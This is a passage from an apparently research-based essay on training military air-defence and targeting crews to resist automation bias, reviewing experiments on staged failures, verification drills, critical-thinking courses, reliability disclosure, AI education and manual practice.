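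In the 2010 experiment, the Berlin researchers told all participants to expect five half-hour blocks of work, although the session ended after one block for some and after four for the rest. This kept participants from guessing that the end was near and becoming more alert. The researchers also hid the question about trust in the aid among 17 others. An army that trains the same people every year will find it harder to keep such measures secret.

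Instructors can make failures less predictable by varying when they occur and which function fails, and by running some exercises without failures. They can also place failures in exercises that are officially about something else, such as moving a battery or coordinating with aircraft. They should use a simulator, because if they put false tracks into a system on duty, a crew may mistake a real aircraft for part of the exercise.

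The failure rate is harder to get right. In the 2008 training, the aid missed two faults in ten. Trainees may come to expect failures that often, and Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression of an AI can make people too reluctant to use it. But at a realistic rate, exercises, like experiments, could run for days without a failure.

One compromise is to stage failures more often than they really occur, tell crews afterwards how rare they are, and include long stretches in which the software is right and hesitation is dangerous. One such stretch could be a simulated salvo of 30 ballistic missiles. A crew that had become too suspicious would let some of them through, and the instructor could then show it the damage its refusals had caused, just as a crew that trusted the software too much would be shown the friendly jet it had shot down.

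## Drills that require checking before firing

A verification drill teaches a crew a routine for checking the software, which trainees practise until they follow it before every shot. A staged failure can convince a crew that the software needs checking, but it doesn't teach them how to check it.

In a checklist drill, the operator checks the same items for every target, such as speed, height and transponder reply. In a judgement-first drill, the operator records an answer before seeing the machine's. In an active-search drill, the operator assumes the machine is wrong and looks for evidence of the error.

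### One aircraft and three drills

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes an unidentified aircraft that approached a US Navy cruiser from the direction of Iran. It flew low and slowly in a straight line and did not answer the ship's electronic request for identification. The officer on duty had no automated recommendation to check, but suppose a computer had labelled the aircraft hostile.

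An operator with a checklist would read the values off the display in seconds. Four of them fit an attack: the aircraft came from Iran, headed towards US ships, flew low and did not reply. Only its slow speed did not fit. If the rule is to approve the label when most items match, the operator would approve it.

A judgement-first drill needs a display that can hide the computer's label. It also takes longer than the checklist, because the operator has to interpret the data as well as read them. How much it helps depends on the operator. A beginner who goes by the same four signs would also write down "hostile", and the label would then look like independent confirmation.

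The real officer came close to an active search when he took the idea of an attack seriously and tried to explain the aircraft's slow speed. If the pilot was looking for the ship by eye, he would have flown a search pattern, but his course was straight. If someone ashore had told him where the ship was, he would have flown directly at it, and he wasn't quite doing that. If he was searching by radar, the cruiser would have picked up the signal. The only explanation left was that he meant to fire blind, which seemed far-fetched. The officer also knew that friendly pilots switched off their transponders near hostile territory and sometimes forgot to turn them back on. He held fire and warned the aircraft with the ship's fire-control radar. The pilot immediately turned on his transponder, which identified him as friendly.

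This search required the track's history, data on its radar emissions, knowledge of how both sides fly, and minutes to carry out. An aircraft at 150 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 30 nautical miles. A jet at 600 knots takes three, and a ballistic missile may leave no time to search.

A crew therefore needs a rule for when to skip the search. Cohen and colleagues taught officers to delay action only when the risk of delay was acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation was unusual. Otherwise, officers were to act at once. In their interviews, less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as their ship came within range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced officers gained time by considering the range at which that enemy had actually fired in the past.

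### Telling people to verify

Ordering operators to check is much easier than drilling them, so it matters whether an order is enough. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier spent years studying automation bias in simulated flight. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked at a simplified cockpit display, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. An automated aid announced events and indicated which button to press.

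The aid gave six wrong directives, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. It also failed to announce six events. The researchers told all the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Checking a directive therefore took only a glance at another part of the same screen.

A third of the crews (counting a student working alone as a crew) learned that they could check the aid's directives. Another third learned that they must check every directive. The rest were given the same requirement and a short lesson on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with each directive.

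Only the lesson clearly reduced commission errors. On average, crews who knew only that they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong directives, those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those who had the lesson followed 2.59. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. It came with both right and wrong directives, so it did not show the students which ones needed checking.

Ordering people to check may have helped, but the experiment had only about 32 crews in each group, so the order could have prevented as many as 1.5 errors out of six or caused a few. Skitka reports that the lesson also worked significantly better than the order alone, but the averages and spreads in the report suggest that this difference could be due to chance. The difference between the lesson and the ordinary instructions is less likely to be. Crews who had just heard about automation bias still followed 43%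 of the wrong directives.

None of the instructions significantly reduced omission errors. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. The lesson had told students to watch the instruments even when the aid was silent, but nothing prompts anyone to check when a directive is missing. Most verification drills have the same gap, because they start when a recommendation appears. To catch a missile that the software has not flagged, a crew would need a separate routine, such as scanning the unflagged tracks at set intervals.

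Another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students, shows how much of this problem comes from the aid. Students who had no aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events. Students whose aid failed to announce those six events, but announced nearly all the others, missed 2.44 of them. These students underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. A lesson that only lowers people's opinion of the software may therefore do little to prevent these errors.

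### A second pair of eyes

Armed forces often guard against mistakes by having two people approve an action. In the experiment with 144 students, pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same result.

The crews followed about 54% of the wrong directives, which is surprisingly high for pairs. If two people each had a 54% chance of being fooled, checked independently and could each stop the mistake, they would both be fooled only 29% of the time. A pair would then follow about 1.8 of the six wrong directives instead of 3.25, and the experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size. The co-pilots must have checked less than people working alone, missed the same things as their partners or failed to speak up.

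The co-pilots in the experiment had reason to check less, because each had a stack of multiplication problems to solve, which simulated navigation and radio work, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

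Skitka's participants were students, but a parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots. That study had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped. For a weapons crew, the student results suggest giving the second person a separate job, such as checking the planned flights while the first checks the radar data, and having the second person report before hearing the first person's opinion. Skitka did not test this arrangement.

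### Looking without seeing

A crew can also complete all the checks and learn nothing from them. In the 2010 Berlin experiment, five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis did this. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the students had decided and asked them what they had seen.

Reichenbach and colleagues found that four of the five students who followed an automated aid's mistaken advice after checking it could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the reading they had opened showed it far below normal. The fourth had looked at two readings but could not recall how they compared. The fifth knew that the data contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it anyway. Of the 77 students who had caught the mistake, only four had trouble recalling their checks.

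A memory test can't fully separate failing to notice a number from forgetting it. Some students may have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered a value that fitted their decision. But timing data from an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggest a lapse of attention. Of the 18 people who followed a false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the information they needed to check it. People who caught the error had spent much longer on the readings that did not fit, while those who missed it had spent no longer on these than on ordinary readings.

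In the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed false advice had completed the check. An instructor who scored them on completed steps would have given all 16 full marks. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs criticised the crews' training for its rote drills, and these results suggest how such drills can fail. Repetition makes the sequence of clicks automatic, so the operator's attention can wander. Since nearly every check confirms the recommendation, operators also come to expect confirmation before they look.

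Completing the steps still matters, because an operator who never opens the data can't notice a contradiction there. But the score should depend mainly on what the operator learned from the data. For example, an instructor could have trainees say what speed and height they would expect if the label were right, then open the reading and say whether it fits. Instructors could also plant a contradictory value in some exercises, in a different reading each time, and record who notices it.

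Saying a value aloud can also become a habit, and the Berlin researchers did not test any of these methods. But a prediction gives the operator something definite to compare with the reading. The students who reported a normal nitrogen flow may have been reporting what they expected to see. A drill that makes people state their expectation first would make the mismatch harder to overlook.

### Training officers to question their conclusions

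In the 1990s, Cohen and colleagues developed a course that taught naval officers to reason rather than follow a sequence of steps. They based it on interviews about real incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage an unidentified contact, such as a slow aircraft from Iran.

Officers learned to develop a suspicion into a story. If they suspected that an aircraft was hostile, they asked why its country would attack now, why it would target this ship and use this aircraft, how the pilot had found the ship, and what he would do next. They then compared the story with the evidence and tried to explain whatever did not fit. If the story needed too many unlikely assumptions, they built another one around a different intention. Meanwhile, they prepared for the possibility that their preferred story was wrong.

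To keep the officers from settling on a conclusion too early, the instructor told them that an imaginary, infallible crystal ball showed their conclusion was false despite all the evidence. They had to explain how that could be. When they found an explanation, the instructor said the crystal ball ruled it out, and they had to find another. One exercise used two Iranian fighters that had circled in broad daylight while locking their radar onto a US cruiser. The officers had to explain first how the fighters could be hostile, and then how they could be harmless. Cohen and colleagues report that after about 30 minutes of practice, trainees began to look for such explanations without the crystal ball.

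Researchers tested the course twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, 40 naval officers took a 90-minute version, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, 35 officers from all the services had two training sessions of two hours each, with practice on a simulator, but there was no comparison group. In both places, officers watched simulated tracks before and after the training, and the researchers paused the simulation three times to ask what each officer thought and why.

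| Measure, per pause | Newport: untrained | Newport: trained | Monterey: before | Monterey: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of that evidence | 0.40 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments of the track | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All three gains were statistically significant in Monterey, but in Newport only the gain in conflicting evidence was. Of the trained Newport officers, 13% made contingency plans for engaging the track, compared with 6% of the untrained ones. The Monterey officers' arguments increased in number after the training, and their quality did not fall. A retired naval officer rated the quality of the arguments from before the training at 5.3 out of 10 and those from after it at 5.4, without knowing which were which.

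The effect on the officers' conclusions was less consistent. In both tests, training improved accuracy in one of the two scenarios and made no difference in the other. In the scenario where it helped, 77% of trained officers in Newport agreed with the retired officer's assessment, compared with 43% of untrained ones. In Monterey, agreement rose from 60% to 81%, although the improvement was significant at only one of the three pauses.

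The Newport scenario that showed the improvement involved aircraft that might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to call them hostile. Training that simply made officers slower to suspect an attack would also have raised the score in this scenario. Trained officers also found more conflicting evidence, whether or not they agreed with the assessment in question, and this is better support for improved judgement.

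The officers trained to doubt their conclusions were no less confident in their preferred assessment, and those in Monterey may have become slightly more confident. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* that a similar course for the Army did not reduce officers' confidence or make them oversensitive to new information.

These results are the best reply to the objection that people look at information without taking it in. An officer can't explain why an attacker would fly so slowly without taking in the speed. But the researchers told the officers exactly what to do at each pause, such as listing the evidence against a given assessment. The tests therefore show that officers could do this better after training, but don't show that they would think to do it during a watch. The simulated display also marked nearly all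 the tracks as unknown, so officers had no automated recommendation to resist. Cohen and colleagues mention a course that applied the method to helicopter pilots and their decision aids, but give no results for it.

Some of the gain in Monterey could have come from practice with the simulator, which was new to many of the officers. Two later field studies controlled for practice by giving all participants the same exercises but teaching only half of them critical thinking. According to *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making*, those who were taught it made better decisions in both studies. In the second, which used a realistic simulator, the advantage appeared specifically on problems they had not practised.

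### Deciding before the advice appears

Research on AI advice has concentrated on delaying the advice, which is a simpler way to make people think. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

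In a 2021 online experiment, delaying an AI's suggestions reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on them. The analysis covered 199 Americans who looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. When the AI was wrong, the first group followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the others.

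However, the delay did not make people as accurate as those working without AI on the questions that the AI got wrong. People answered 27% of these correctly with the delay and 8% without it, but those who had no AI answered 49% correctly. Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same with the delay (57%) as without it (56%). These figures imply that people with the delay did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. As with Course B's operator, part of the gain was offset because people also rejected more correct advice.

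More recent results are also mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that misleading AI advice influenced trainee teachers less when they had to judge a classroom problem before seeing the advice. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The measures failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, whom an army also has to train.

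The study of trainee teachers also raises the possibility that people become attached to their first answer and defend it against good advice. People rejected correct advice at a high rate in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which, like the case of the Vincennes, suggests that the danger is real. A judgement-first drill for air defence should therefore include cases where the operator's first answer is wrong and the computer is right.

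It is not known whether people keep making their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice once they are no longer required to. *AI Watchdog* describes the evidence for forcing functions as coming from single decisions made while the measure was in force. In the 2021 experiment, each person worked under two conditions, so some moved from delayed to immediate advice, but the reported results combine both orders. The field studies of critical-thinking instruction are more encouraging because participants took the test after the training had ended. However, these studies tested a way of reasoning rather than the habit of answering before the machine does.

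The habit of checking may well fade. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* points out that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Operators who are free to skip an annoying check have little reason to keep doing it when the computer agrees with them nearly every time.

An armed force could avoid relying on habit by having the software hide the label until the operator enters a judgement. This would become a permanent procedure, and training would make operators quick and accurate at it. It could suit a targeting cell that has several minutes for each vehicle. A Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles with the system in automatic mode could not use it in the same way, because the system may fire before the operator has decided what to enter.

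## Teaching how the automation works and where it fails

Crews rarely have time to check every recommendation thoroughly, so it would help them to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The declaration urges states to train the people who use these systems to understand what the systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias.

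A course on how the automation works and where it fails could teach either of two quite different subjects. One is the particular system, including how often it errs, why, and in which conditions. The other is AI in general, such as how a computer learns from examples. A sergeant who has used a targeting program for a year may know exactly which vehicles it confuses without being able to define machine learning, while an officer with a computer science degree may not know which ones it confuses.

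### Knowing which recommendations to doubt

A single reliability figure describes a system's average performance, but an operator judges one recommendation at a time. In the late 1990s Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman argued that operators should learn situation-specific trust, relying on a system in situations it handles well and checking it in others. Training of this kind teaches operators to recognize cues that a recommendation is doubtful. Anthony Masalonis and Parasuraman later applied the idea to air traffic control.

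A hypothetical classifier labels vehicles in satellite pictures as missile launchers. Of its last 1,000 labels, 950 were right. Most of the 50 errors came from pictures taken when the sun was low, because a long shadow can make an ordinary lorry appear to carry a launch tube. The operator has time to check 200 of the 1,000 labels, and we assume that checking a wrong label always reveals the error.

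| Pictures | Labels | Wrong labels | Errors found by checking 200 at random | Errors found by checking all low-sun pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sun | 800 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Low sun | 200 | 34 | 7 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 34 |

An operator who knows only that the classifier is 95% reliable has no reason to check one label rather than another, and finds about 10 errors. With the same effort, an operator who has learned about the shadows finds 34 without rejecting any more correct labels. Learning about the shadows improves discrimination between correct and incorrect labels, which a general warning to be careful would not do.

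The cue has to be something the operator can see before deciding. The height of the sun works as a cue because the screen shows the time of the picture and the operator can see the shadows. The classifier may also do badly on vehicles missing from its training data, but an operator who has never seen those data can't act on that.

The training also has a drawback. In the high-sun row, random checks would have caught three of the 16 errors, but the operator who follows the cue catches none. Moving 40 of the 200 checks to high-sun pictures would reduce the total found from 34 to about 28, but it would give the operator some chance of noticing if the classifier began to fail in good light as well.

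### Two experiments in air traffic control

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested such training on air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation. The controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training on the tool's lower reliability in those conditions.

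The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the conditions they had heard about, but they performed no better overall than the other group. They reported more of the real conflicts and also more that were not real, which Masalonis calls a shift in bias. They had become more willing to report a conflict, with no sign that they were better at telling real conflicts from false ones.

They also said they were more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question. This was mostly appropriate, because the tool was usually right. The example of the satellite pictures also suggests this would happen, since people who learn where a system is weak may relax everywhere else. That would be a serious side effect for a weapons crew, because the lesson covers only the failures that instructors know about, and the crew may be less alert to others afterwards.

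The second experiment had a better result. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 people with no experience of the work to reroute aircraft around storms. Each possible route had a score that combined weather, congestion and delay, and participants tried to choose the route with the best score. Software with either high or low reliability recommended one or more routes. Participants could examine the alternatives themselves, but they had limited time and also had to watch the airspace and handle messages in a log.

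All participants learned how to do the task. Half also learned how the researchers had built the software, how it produced its recommendations and when those would be reliable. The group with this extra training did better when the workload was high. When it was low, the two groups did about equally well, because even participants without the extra training had time to compare routes themselves.

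Knowing where the software fails matters in combat, where operators are most likely to lack the time to check its output. The verification drills that seem to work best take minutes, whereas an operator who already knows that the software is unreliable near a storm front can use that knowledge at once. The trained group did no better than the other group when there was no software to help, so its advantage probably did not come from greater general ability.

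Still, each group had only eight people, all volunteers rerouting imaginary aircraft. The route score also combines the benefits of following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Since the extra lesson covered both how the software worked and when to trust it, the experiment can't separate the effects of those two parts. Woroch and colleagues credit the part on when to trust the software, which seems right to me only in the sense that participants could apply that part directly.

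### What silence from a transponder means

A simpler lesson is to tell operators how often the system is right, which researchers call reliability disclosure. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) summarises their experiments in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report. The soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the other person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

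When a figure doesn't answer a soldier's identification signal, the chance that the figure is a friend depends on the transponder failure rate and the mix of friends and enemies, neither of which the soldier can see. Suppose a patrol meets 50 friends, 50 enemies and no civilians. If one in ten transponders fails, five friends and all 50 enemies will be silent, so 9% of the silent figures are friends. If four in ten fail, the share is 29%. A soldier who misjudges the failure rate will shoot too readily or hesitate too long.

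In the experiments, participants had difficulty estimating the system's reliability. Their trust depended on how reliable they believed it was, and their reliance depended on their trust, so a wrong belief could lead them to rely on it inappropriately. Telling them its true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. The researchers judged what was appropriate by comparing each participant's threshold for shooting with the best threshold, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs.

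This is the clearest success for instruction on a weapons task, and the instruction is only one sentence long. But the researchers had fixed the share of enemies in advance, which nobody can do for a real patrol. If a patrol meets 90 friends and ten enemies, and one in ten friendly transponders fails, nine friends and ten enemies will be silent. Nearly half of the silent figures are then friends, although the device is as reliable as before. Soldiers who learn only the failure rate could therefore be badly misled when they move from a front line to a rear area. They need to practise combining the failure rate with what they know about who is nearby.

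A reliability figure can help soldiers set the right threshold, but they need other evidence, such as uniforms or behaviour, to tell apart two people who give no signal. In a later experiment that Bryant describes, however, participants became better at telling friends from enemies when the display showed reliability as a graphic that faded as reliability fell. A display can also update the figure, whereas soldiers may remember the one they learned in training long after it has changed.

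Hollands also described a related experiment, on automatic target detection software, in an email quoted in Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*. Participants who knew about the detector's bias became more likely to identify targets in line with it, whereas an instructor who describes a bias probably expects trainees to correct for it. Following the detector may have been sensible, since participants found targets much better with it than without it, regardless of its bias.

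### When an explanation raises trust too far

Explaining why an automated system makes mistakes can lead operators to rely on it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. Students who saw the aid make errors distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that was unwarranted.

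An unexplained error makes a device seem broken. Learning that shade under a tree can resemble a man makes the same error understandable, and the device seems competent again, although its error rate has not changed. The explanation helps students catch errors only if they then treat slides with heavy shade differently.

Explaining a staged failure in reassuring technical terms could undo some of the benefit of exposing trainees to it, and they may leave the simulator as trusting as they entered it. Asking them to predict the automation's errors on new pictures would show whether the explanation taught them anything useful.

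Showing people how a decision aid works can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor showed participants an aid's algorithm as text or as a diagram, and both formats affected how much they said they trusted the aid.

### Systems whose makers can't list the failures

The air traffic tool in the 2003 experiment did worse when aircraft left their flight plans, a weakness that an instructor could explain in one sentence. A classifier trained on millions of pictures has no list of assumptions to explain. Its makers can measure how often it errs on pictures they have, but can't predict every kind of picture it will get wrong. De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) observed in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* that more advanced algorithms make it harder for operators to verify how a system reaches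 its decisions. CSET's *Trusted Partners* adds that learned systems have vulnerabilities of their own and can change as they adapt to new surroundings. Most research on trust concerns older automation, so there is little direct evidence on how to train people for these systems.

Instructors can still teach the results of testing. A table of error rates by weather, distance and type of vehicle would give operators cues like the low sun in the example. But a table with five kinds of weather, four distances and six types of vehicle has 120 cells. Showing that the error rate in one cell is below 5% takes 59 pictures without an error, the same number as for an operator, so the whole table takes 7,080. Adding a season or a new camera multiplies that number. Most real tables will have some cells based on only a few pictures, and an honest instructor would mark those as unknown.

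Operators can also learn to recognise when they are outside the tested conditions altogether. For this they need to know where and when the test pictures were taken and what was in them, rather than a list of failures. If the testers used pictures of desert in summer, an operator looking at a snow-covered forest should disregard the 95% figure. The classifier may work well in the forest, but nobody has measured it. Until someone does, the operator has to check its output as if it were unreliable or leave the decision to people with better information.

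Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. A learned classifier can give a high score to a wrong label, particularly on a picture unlike anything in its training data, because the same process produces both the label and the score. Checking only the labels with low scores sometimes works well, but it misses these errors. A course should therefore include wrong labels with high scores, so that trainees don't treat the score as independent evidence that the label is right.

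Such lessons are less durable in war than in air traffic control for two reasons. Retraining the software can make the table out of date, just as it can a set of staged failures, and an enemy, unlike a storm, can study the software. If crews learn to trust labels on vehicles in open ground at noon, an enemy should place its decoys in those conditions. A crew's knowledge of where the system is reliable is therefore worth keeping secret, and someone has to check it regularly against what the unit finds on the ground.

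### General education about AI

Teaching operators about AI in general avoids some of these problems, since the lessons apply to every system and remain valid after software updates. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) is the largest study of whether such knowledge protects people from automation bias. It tested 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

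Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

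People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

If individuals follow the same curve as they learn, a one-day introduction to AI could worsen soldiers' judgment by replacing their wariness with misplaced confidence. But the study compared different people at one time, and those who know a lot about AI also differ from others in their education and interests. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly, and these questions made up a fifth of the measure of AI background. The rest came from people's reported experience of AI and their exposure to it,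 so a high score reflects having used and heard of AI more than understanding it.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets volunteered through a compulsory course in international relations, for a little extra credit. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

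The main analysis covers advice from the AI in the five easier rounds, where the picture always contained enough information to reveal a mistake.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
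| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The second row better shows how easily the AI misled people. The rates in the first row are about half as high because they also count rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as equal algorithm aversion, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The figures may not support this. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds would be nearly nine in ten of those with correct advice, and cadets are unlikely to have refused that much of it. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, which shows agreement with the AI rather than aversion to it. Since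 the cadets were also more accurate in practice, the two groups probably differed in how often they had anything to correct, so similar totals could result from quite different attitudes to advice.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training produced it, because nobody assigned some cadets to learn about AI and others not to. West Point also selects its students, and the task was close to their future job, which gave them a reason to take it seriously. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, compared with 72% of the cadets. Its practice score was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its members may have had good reason to defer to someone else.

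The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because identifying an aircraft from its wings requires no knowledge of technology. But the experiment measured how people respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI, and people may have understood that label differently in 2025, after chatbots came into wide use. The researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI since 2022.

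The strongest reason to doubt that AI education made the difference is the researchers' own statistical analysis. The cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background and the public scored 0.25. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, people with higher scores should have followed less wrong advice, but they did not. The gap between cadets and public in following wrong advice also remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. However, the index may be too crude to settle the matter, and an analysis that looks for a straight-line relationship could miss a curve like the one in the earlier study.

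This is less surprising given what the index measures. For one quiz question, participants had to identify the types of machine learning as supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Someone can know this without knowing which aircraft a particular program tends to confuse.

One result suggests that the cadets used information about the system well. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to matched members of the public. Preferring a tested adviser is sensible, although it didn't help here because the researchers made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often. General education might teach people to ask how well a system has been tested, which would make lessons about each system more effective. West Point could find out by teaching its AI material to half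 of a year group in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and testing everyone in between.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour programme in AI literacy. It ran from June to August 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically important errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

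Wrong advice still misled physicians after twenty hours of general training, even though they were judging cases in their own profession and were free to ignore the chatbot. The training may still have helped, since all the participants had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse.

The difference between the groups also overstates the automation bias. Correct suggestions can raise a physician's score, so even a physician who spotted every planted error would have lost help that the other group received. To separate that lost help from the harm from the wrong suggestions, the trial would have needed a third group that worked without the chatbot.

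A later trial in Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests more specific information. It was seeking 50 participants in March 2026. According to its registration, physicians learn the chatbot's overall accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case to indicate which recommendations deserve a check. Because the trial combines both kinds of information, a good result would not show which one a course for weapons operators should copy.

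## Regular practice without the automation

An operator who knows that a classifier makes mistakes when the sun is low still has to look at the picture and decide what the vehicle is. After a year of approving the software's labels, the operator may be worse at this than before. In manual practice, instructors switch off some of the software's functions, and the crew does that work itself.

Practice without the automation could preserve the skill operators need to judge the software's answer, such as working out what an aircraft is likely to be from its speed, height and heading. It could also restore attention, because someone who has just done a task by hand may watch it more closely when the software takes over again. Instructors need to know which effect to expect, because attention can drift within an hour, while skill probably takes much longer to fade.

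Operators have to take over when automation fails, but while it works they get no practice at the tasks involved. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one" (quoted in Strauch's 2017 tribute of the same name). She suggested that operators run the system by hand now and then, or practise in a simulator if that isn't feasible.

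Operators can't verify a recommendation unless they can identify targets themselves. Opening the picture doesn't help a soldier who can't tell a missile launcher from a lorry. But this skill isn't enough, because a soldier who has it may still not open the picture, or may glance at it and see what the label suggested.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The idea of using manual work to restore attention comes from research on adaptive automation, in which a task can switch between person and machine while it is being done. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes a US Navy programme that studied adaptive automation for combat aircraft, mainly to keep pilots' workload manageable.

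*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short return to manual control would help people notice automation failures. In three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

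All the groups were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterwards. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through a night watch. The gain, though statistically significant, may also be small.

Later experiments have not reproduced the lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute spells of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. The students noticed more malfunctions and responded faster during the manual spells, but the improvement did not carry over to the automated periods. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring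 Performance*, tested 60 people and found that a manual spell in the middle of the session had no significant effect, although monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the simulation software.

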